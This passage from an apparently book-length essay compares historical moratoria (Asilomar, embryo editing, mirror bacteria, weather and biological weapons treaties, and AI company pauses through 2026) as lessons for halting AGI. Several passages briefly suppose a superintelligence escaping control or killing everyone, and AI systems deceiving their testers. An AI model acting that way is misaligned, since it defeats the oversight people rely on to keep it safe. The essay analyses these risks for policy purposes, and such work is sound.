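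The objection should make people who fear a new technology less confident, but it cannot show that they are wrong. People also warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, and governments did great harm by ignoring them. The supersonic ban doesn't fit the critic's pattern either, because the substitute was an ordinary jet, which was slower but quieter and cheaper to run. A decision to stop a technology has to be judged by how dangerous that technology is and what people will use instead.

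AGI differs from nuclear power in what would replace it and in how bad the worst case could be. Germany replaced its reactors largely with coal power, which was already killing people through air pollution. If governments halted work on superintelligence, people would mostly keep using existing AI and their own brains. That would be a loss if superintelligence would have cured diseases, but it would not create a new danger. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but engineers learned from each major accident how to make later reactors safer, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone.

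But a terrible worst case is not enough to justify a stop, because people can imagine one for almost any technology. Its probability matters too. Decades of operating records let people estimate how often nuclear reactors fail. No such record exists for superintelligence, so people who want to halt it have to explain in some detail how it would escape control, and people who want to build it have to explain why it would not.

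## Moratoria on genetic research

In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, and the biologists had almost no data on the danger. Most of the pause ended seven months later, once biologists had agreed on safety rules. Scientists have since called for similar halts to editing human embryos for pregnancy, which one researcher has already done, and to creating "mirror" bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

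### The experiment that Berg put off

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to destroy the DNA of invading viruses. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so pieces it cuts from any two organisms will join to form recombinant DNA. Researchers could insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copied the gene whenever they multiplied.

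In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, called Berg to object that bacteria carrying these genes might infect people. Berg saw little danger at first, but he could not rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

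Other laboratories carried on. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, put frog DNA into *E. coli* with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, without Berg's knowledge. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) notes that Mertz had given up this kind of cloning for safety reasons, and that Cohen and Boyer later received the patents. Researchers elsewhere then began asking for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same sort of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned, and he recalled being "really shocked".

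Private agreements didn't work well either. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had hybrid viruses that he thought might be dangerous, and wanted to share them only with researchers who promised to take precautions. NIH adopted his idea, but according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a number of researchers who signed such agreements broke them. Donald Fredrickson ran NIH after this episode and oversaw its rules on this research.

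### What the scientists deferred

After hearing about the new methods at a conference in June 1973, biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues in April 1974. That July he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

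- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or a new ability to produce toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The signatories asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. The deferral of other experiments had no set end date and would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

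Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) recounts that a company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred work.

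### The meeting at Asilomar

In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the research. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless.

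Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the safeguards to that risk. Participants no longer had to choose between allowing all experiments and allowing none. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted using bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries and how the Department of Labor might regulate their workplaces. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

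On the last morning, the Asilomar participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Watson and Cohen. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks. Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

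### How the rules tied containment to risk

NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day, but took until mid-1976 to issue full guidelines. When its advisers produced a weaker draft in 1975, Berg and many other biologists protested, and the advisers tightened it. The final version gave each type of experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes them as follows:

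| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | The whole laboratory kept at negative air pressure |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A strain altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
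| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

The physical barriers made a spill less likely, and the weakened bacteria made it less serious. The barriers still mattered with an EK2 strain, because a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, and some 10,000 might survive if all of it spilled.

Scientists could revise the rules as they learned more. At workshops in 1977 and 1978, they concluded that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH first substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and later moved many experiments into lower-risk categories. Peterson reports no escapes from laboratories after the work resumed.

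### How long the pause lasted and what it cost

The general deferral lasted from July 1974 to February 1975, but some researchers waited much longer. Many experiments with animal DNA required weakened bacteria that nobody had finished developing, and others needed high-containment laboratories, which were scarce and expensive. Peterson dates the resumption to the guidelines of mid-1976, almost two years after the letter. One of Fredrickson's colleagues warned him that scientists waiting for the guidelines were "close to mutiny".

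Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars modifying his laboratory, and some of his planned experiments would need further work. Nobody seems to have calculated the total cost of the restrictions, including any delay to medicines. It was probably small compared with that of the German nuclear phase-out, because most research never stopped and the restrictions eased within a few years.

Berg and his colleagues had to decide on precautions without knowing whether the feared epidemics would come. None did, so Watson could later say that the precautions had been unnecessary. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar should ignore both the absence of disasters and the enormous benefits that followed. A short pause to find out whether an experiment might spread cancer seems reasonable even if the answer turns out to be no. The strictest rules of 1976, which rested partly on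 guesses and lasted longer than the pause, are harder to defend.

### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine says that scientists universally observed the moratorium. This is a strong claim, since people could have done experiments in private, but historians have found no well-known violation. Only a limited number of laboratories had the skills and materials, and many of the people in charge knew one another. NIH paid for most of the American research and could withdraw its grants. The government had no legal power to regulate private companies, but it later said it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

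Scientists also had little to gain from secretly breaking a moratorium. A biologist wins credit for a discovery by publishing it in enough detail for others to repeat the work, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it to benefit. A company, by contrast, can keep its methods secret and still sell the product.

Commercial interests were already becoming a problem during the pause, but in 1974 nobody had a product to sell, and a few months' delay threatened no existing business. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before the guidelines came out. Yi notes that researchers at Boyer's university broke the NIH rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

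### The people and questions left out

Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the Asilomar participants an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss it. The organisers had invited one of the group's members, Jonathan Beckwith, but when he couldn't come, they declined to invite the younger colleague he suggested. They also considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who would control the research. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks Meselson would have improved the discussion of the threat from these weapons.

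At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses, which probably helped the meeting reach agreement in less than four days. But the people who would live near the laboratories had no vote on how much risk was acceptable, and scientists who wanted to continue their own work had an obvious interest in the outcome. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

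The public got involved anyway. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and passed its own safety ordinance in 1977. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed. Fredrickson opened NIH's process to public comment, and non-scientists later filled a third of the seats on its advisory committee. These reforms addressed part of the complaint, but they came after the scientists had settled the main question of whether to resume the research at all.

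### Editing human embryos

Human genetic engineering, which Baltimore had kept off the agenda, became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA. Doctors now use it to treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. If someone edits an embryo and a woman carries it to birth, the child may carry the change, along with any mistakes, in every cell and pass them on to later generations. The child cannot consent. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by having a clinic test their embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

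By 2018 many countries banned using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The US Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited the practice but set no specific criminal penalty. Scientists' position was less clear. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. But in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

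He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead and recruited couples in which the man had HIV, then edited their embryos to try to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had a safe way to keep such fathers from infecting their children. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born later. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was imitating, and their long-term effects are unknown. Several American scientists knew about his plans but did not make them public. A Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

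The rules did not stop He Jiankui, but the reaction to his experiment probably deterred others. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 did not go ahead after his health ministry called them premature. In the same year, Berg and 17 other scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, initially for perhaps five years.

In May 2025, two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy, one international and one American, joined an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, in calling for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. The industry had a commercial reason to support this, since companies that treat existing patients make no money from edited babies and could be damaged by a scandal.

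Other companies do want to edit embryos. In 2025 the American start-ups Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced research aimed at preventing inherited disease. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million and would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown the method was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in countries with looser laws, such as the United Arab Emirates. At the start of 2026 the American restriction was still in force, no country had expressly authorised the practice, and neither company had announced a pregnancy. This restraint is less secure than it was in 2018 because private investors can now pay for work that public funders refuse to support.

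### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make small mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

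In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a cell could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules and cut up bacterial proteins to prepare some of their defences. Both processes might largely fail against reversed molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through soil and oceans and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Suitable antibiotics could perhaps treat some patients, but not whole ecosystems.

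One objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could enable the cells to use others. No one can test the whole argument without making the organism. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support the attempt, unless strong new evidence shows that they would be safe. They wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue. Some of them had once hoped to make a mirror cell, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards it.

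The scientists who called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria estimated that creating one was at least a decade away. Stopping this early has advantages, because no company depends on the product and no patient is waiting for it. Many participants at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 endorsed the call, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Neither the call nor the recommendation is legally binding.

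At further meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists debated which research to restrict. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Banning only mirror cells would still allow almost every step towards making one, while banning the mirror ribosome would give up useful research to prevent something that still needs many other advances.

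### What carries over to AGI

Useful and dangerous work are harder to separate for AGI than for the mirror ribosome. A pregnancy and a living mirror cell are easy to define, but there is no equally clear point at which a useful AI system becomes dangerous. Developers use much the same methods to build a better coding assistant as they would to approach superintelligence, and they often discover what a model can do only after training it. A halt would probably have to rely on a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computing used in training, which would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

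The Asilomar method of matching safeguards to estimated risk seems easier to copy. Grace suggests that AI laboratories agree in advance on precautions for well-defined situations, including stopping a line of research. But the biologists could make their experiments safer by weakening the bacteria, then test whether this had worked. AI researchers can study weaker models, but may not learn from them how a much more capable system would behave. If the danger lies in a system that can deceive its testers or escape their control, testing that system might cause the disaster.

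Government funders would also have less control over AI. NIH paid for most of the work it wanted to restrain, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI with money from investors and customers. A government that cut its AI grants would barely slow these companies. It would need powers over them or their suppliers. The enzyme seller's notice in 1974 is a small example of how a supplier can help restrain research.

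The difference in profits matters at least as much. When Berg asked colleagues to wait, there was no product yet, while AI companies already earn large revenues and expect far more from the next model. A biologist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps a discovery, but an AI company that stopped alone for that long could lose customers and staff and fall behind its rivals. It might still agree to stop if its rivals did too. Berg had learned in 1973 that giving up an experiment on his own did not stop others from planning it, and he then asked the whole field to wait.

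## Treaties against weather modification and biological weapons

Berg's colleagues had little to gain from secretly breaking their moratorium. Giving up a weapon is harder for governments that may one day fight each other, because one that does so could face an enemy that kept it. The United States and the Soviet Union still agreed in the 1970s to treaties against using the weather as a weapon and against biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, both countries kept the weather treaty, but the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty on an enormous scale.

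### Rainmaking in the Vietnam War

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along dirt roads through Laos, which the summer monsoon turned to mud. From March 1967 to July 1972, the US military tried to make the mud last longer by dropping burning cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide from aircraft into clouds over Laos and parts of Vietnam and Cambodia. The smoke freezes cloud droplets that are still liquid below freezing point. Freezing releases heat, so the air in the cloud rises faster and draws in more moist air from below. The cloud grows, then collapses as rain falls.

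Pentagon officials described the campaign to a U.S. Senate subcommittee at a secret hearing in March 1974. Crews had flown 2,602 missions and used 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. The effect of seeding a cloud usually lasted about half an hour. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the campaign had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas, but there were too few weather stations on the ground to check.

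It is even harder to tell whether the extra rain did any military good. Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 supply movements a week at the beginning of April 1971 and fewer than 900 a week by the end of June. But the monsoon would have stopped much of this traffic anyway, and one of the sharpest weekly falls came while a typhoon was adding to the rain. That June, the military counted 329 cases in which seeded rain had probably reached a stretch of road, and reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage in 46 of them. Nobody knows how many of the 46 would have flooded without seeding. The officer who briefed the senators called the results "limited and unverifiable". He said that seeding works only where heavy rain falls naturally, and hinders an army only where the roads are primitive.

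Few people in the government knew about the campaign. The Pentagon official responsible for East Asia first learned of it from a newspaper column. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told senators in 1972 that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam, and had to correct himself two years later. *Make It Rain*, Kristine Harper's 2017 history of American weather control, describes how much officials feared exposure. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, warned him that critics would accuse the country of opening a "Pandora's box". According to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, the State Department had approved the project only on condition that it end if it became legally or politically controversial.

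The seeding missions became controversial with press reports in 1971 and a full exposé in the New York Times in July 1972. The last mission flew that month, although in earlier years the seeding season had lasted until November. FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention* records that the government also renounced the hostile use of climate modification in July 1972, even if it became feasible.

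### The 1976 convention

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the environmental modification (ENMOD) convention in August 1975, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 78 parties on its page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. That is fewer than half of the world's states, but it includes the United States, Russia and China.

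Each party promises not to damage another party by deliberately manipulating natural processes, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe", and any one of the three is enough. The Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (ICRC, 2026) gives the definitions the negotiators agreed on. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant harm to human life, resources or other assets. In ideal conditions, American crews could join clouds into a storm about 20 miles across, or some 800 square kilometres, so a similar campaign today could well count as widespread. The convention does not ban smaller attacks or attacks on states that have not joined.

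The convention expressly allows peaceful weather modification, and the parties promise to share information about it. Banning the technique altogether would have been difficult. In early 1967 the navy laboratory that had tested cloud seeding for use in Laos also sent a team to India to relieve a drought. In the Soviet Union, soldiers fired shells and rockets to protect crops from hail. According to a written statement to the Senate subcommittee, nobody could separate militarily useful research on clouds from civilian research. The negotiators avoided this problem by banning only hostile use.

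No inspectors enforce the convention. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. Governments have also lost interest. The parties held review conferences in 1984 and 1992, but when the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes.

### Whether the convention curtailed research

Cremer and Kemp use this case as evidence that countries can work together to stop a technology, and write that the convention "seems to have successfully curtailed further research". But the convention doesn't forbid research, so it could only have discouraged research indirectly, by removing one reason to do it.

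The dates don't support their claim well either. American federal spending on weather modification research fell by 24% in the 1974 financial year, before the superpowers had begun to negotiate, while other federal research spending rose by 11%. The armed services had cut their unclassified research budget for weather modification to zero by the 1978 financial year, before the convention came into force. They knew by then that it was coming, so it may have contributed to the last cuts, but Harper attributes the military's retreat mainly to the scandal.

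The convention probably wasn't the main cause of the decline in military research, because civilian research, which it encourages, shrank too. The National Science Foundation's budget for weather modification fell from $5.4 million in 1976 to $1 million in 1982. The dry years of the 1960s had ended, critics complained of badly designed experiments, and no agency wanted to lead the work.

The better explanation is that cloud seeding proved less useful than the people who used it had expected. After a trial in 1966, the American commander in the Pacific called it a potentially "valuable tactical weapon", and Johnson's advisers later debated flooding a North Vietnamese river basin. By 1974, the Pentagon's own witnesses agreed with a senator who compared the programme to an elephant that had laboured and brought forth a mouse. The convention probably makes another attempt harder, but nobody knows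 whether anyone would have wanted to try again without it.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons are a better test, because they had performed well in trials. In the 1960s American aircraft released live germs over the Pacific, upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and many of the animals became infected. The army produced germs for weapons at a factory in Arkansas. Yet on 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research.

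Nixon's public reason for renouncing biological weapons was that they have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including epidemics that might spread around the world. A general could not be sure that an epidemic would spare his own troops. The germs also take days to make people ill, and their effect depends on wind and sunlight, so they are of little use during a battle.

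Nixon's advisers had other reasons as well. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that if anyone used germs against the country, he would reply with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that developing germ weapons would show poorer countries how to kill on a large scale cheaply. Joy admired this reasoning. The announcement also improved the government's reputation when people around the world were condemning its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, though it gave up neither that day.

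The United States therefore gave up a weapon that worked but that it thought it could do without. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the end of cloud seeding, but it does not show that a government would give up a weapon it considered decisive.

### The Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, goes much further than the ENMOD convention. A 1925 treaty had already banned the use of germs in war, and this convention also banned developing, producing and stockpiling them as weapons. Parties may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines.

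The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreigners inspect its laboratories, and Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. As with ENMOD, a state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that formally administered the convention, but it expanded its weapons programme after signing. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medical products. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an effort that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, and its scientists tried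 to use new genetic engineering methods to make germs resist antibiotics.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory, but Meselson, who looked into the outbreak in the 1980s, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He learned otherwise only after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could take a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By the time they published this in 1994, a senior scientist had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

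Some of the people who ran the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of recent work. Nixon's announcement had not convinced his rivals because they could not check it. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and also removed one of the reasons for it.

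### Why the violation was easy to hide

Vaccines and biological weapons require much the same equipment, so a factory that grows anthrax for a vaccine can also grow it for a bomb. Staff can sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrive. A state does not need a stockpile, since it can keep a few frozen vials and grow what it wants when war threatens. Fermenters also give off nothing that a satellite can recognise, whereas nuclear tests can be detected by the tremors and radioactivity they produce.

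The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention made violations even harder to detect. Whether an anthrax culture is legal depends on its purpose, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the culture. Defensive research raises the same problem, because scientists need the germ itself to test a vaccine or gas mask against it.

Inspectors can still uncover a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq with the right to enter almost any site. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons, and visits to buildings missed the programme. The inspectors then found from supply records that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not explain the difference and finally admitted to an offensive programme. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions,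 and no great power has ever agreed to be searched in this way.

### What the ban achieved

The ban did not stop the Soviet Union from running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and it may have helped the Soviets by keeping the United States out of the field. But the United States did destroy its stocks and has never openly made these weapons again. Nearly every country has now joined the convention, and no government claims a right to have such weapons. A state that breaks the ban therefore has to work in secret, which makes it harder to train troops, recruit scientists and sell the weapons to allies.

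No country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan attacked Chinese cities with them during the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention may be part of the reason, but so may the weapons' unpredictability and the fear of nuclear retaliation. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny.

Governments spent most of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. The first objection has some force, because a laboratory can easily hide its purpose. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, shows that governments can open a commercial industry to inspectors. Inspectors routinely visit ordinary chemical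 plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including by considering verification. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, or at the latest before the next review conference, due by 2027. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with a verification system based on AI. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff.

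### The contrast with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Philipp Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), counts 31 countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons. This is the low end of the range of 31 to 38 given earlier, since researchers disagree about what counts as exploring. Of the 31, only 17 started a weapons programme and ten obtained a weapon. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, which leaves nine countries with nuclear weapons today, so 22 of the 31 turned back. The record is less impressive among the 17 countries that started a programme, of which only eight gave up.

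Restraint on nuclear weapons was easier to enforce because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants that are difficult to disguise. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. Inspectors can still miss a plant they don't know about, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

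South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear programmes under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War, but China has enlarged its arsenal, and none of the five has come close to giving up its weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

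### What made restraint easier or harder

The United States and the Soviet Union were most willing to restrict themselves where they had least to lose. They accepted the same rules as everyone else on weather weapons, which hardly worked, and on biological weapons, which the Americans thought they didn't need. On nuclear weapons, which both considered essential, they mainly restricted other countries. A critic can reasonably conclude that treaties only formalize decisions states have already made to do without a weapon.

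The best counterexample is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These were modern weapons that both sides valued. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, watched each other do it, and posted inspectors outside each other's missile factories for thirteen years. But missiles are large objects that inspectors can count, and both sides kept longer-range missiles that could hit the same targets. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

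A treaty's need for inspectors depends on how useful the banned technology is and how easily it can be hidden. The weather treaty could do without them because a state that cheated would have gained little, and a large campaign would have been hard to hide. Hornig had expected meteorologists to notice the oddly shaped clouds in satellite pictures. The biological treaty needed inspectors far more, because one side still wanted the weapon and could hide it. A treaty on AGI would probably need them even more, since many officials think AGI could be decisive. Whether inspectors could see enough would depend largely on how much computing power AGI takes to build.

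The leading powers also could not copy the nuclear treaty by forbidding AGI to everyone except themselves. That arrangement reduces the number of countries that might start a nuclear war, but the countries ahead in AI are the most likely to build a system that escapes control, so they would have to stop their own work.

Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because nobody could control an epidemic. A government that believed the same of superintelligence might likewise decide not to build it, because it would see little military value in doing so. But Soviet leaders couldn't control an epidemic either, and they decided that the weapons were worth having. Even if one government became convinced that superintelligence was uncontrollable, it would still need to know whether its rivals agreed.

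## Pauses by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies, like those governments, fear that a rival would use any pause to get ahead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, tried to solve this with an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders could check, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

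The request resembled Berg's in 1974, but no leading laboratory stopped. That April, Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's schedule rather than agreeing to a pause. Musk founded a new AI company the same year. Within about a year of the request, Google and Anthropic had released rivals to GPT-4.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks the letter was premature. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that he argues the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about research, but the signatories also wanted time to build rules and institutions, which takes years and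 can begin before any model is dangerous.

### The overhang objection

Critics of the letter also argued that a short pause would create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and untried methods that developers could exploit all at once when the pause ended. Suppose that more chips and better methods together let developers quadruple the effective size of their largest training run every year. If they stop large runs for six months but keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models, their first run afterwards can be twice as large as the one they put off. After a two-year pause, it can be sixteen times as large. People would then go from the old models to a far stronger one in a single step, without first seeing several models of intermediate strength and learning from their failures.

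But developers would have reached sixteen times the size in those two years anyway. A rebound can cancel the delay but can't by itself bring AGI sooner than if nobody had paused. People lose the intermediate models and gain two years to prepare with the old ones, which leaves them worse off only if they can learn little from the old ones.

The rebound would probably also be smaller than in this example, because investors buy chips in the hope of better models. They would keep buying during a six-month pause with a known end, but might not during an open-ended one. The objection is therefore strongest against roughly the kind of pause the signatories wanted. A government could also prevent the jump by limiting the size of the first training runs after a pause, but it would then be regulating training long after the pause ended.

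Two other versions of the objection are harder to answer. If only the careful developers pause, the others catch up, and the careful ones have less influence when dangerous systems arrive. And if a halt to large runs lasts ten years while small-scale research continues, training a given system may become so cheap that many more people can do it, which would increase *n* in the unilateralist's curse.

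### Promises to pause on a condition

A company that won't stop now can promise to stop in certain circumstances. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and match its safeguards to the results. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. A company gives up little at first by making such a promise, and it gains a commercial reason to prepare safeguards early, because late ones would delay a product. The weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the policy.

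In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. It would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This is the argument from competition again, and it may well be correct. But the change means that Anthropic is least committed to pausing when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

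In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the company might accept "a meaningful slowdown or pause" if other developers did the same, according to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. That seems too harsh, since a sensible player would also offer to match in Grace's game with an even chance of ruin. However, the offer achieves nothing until somebody gets the rivals to stop together and lets each see that the others have stopped.

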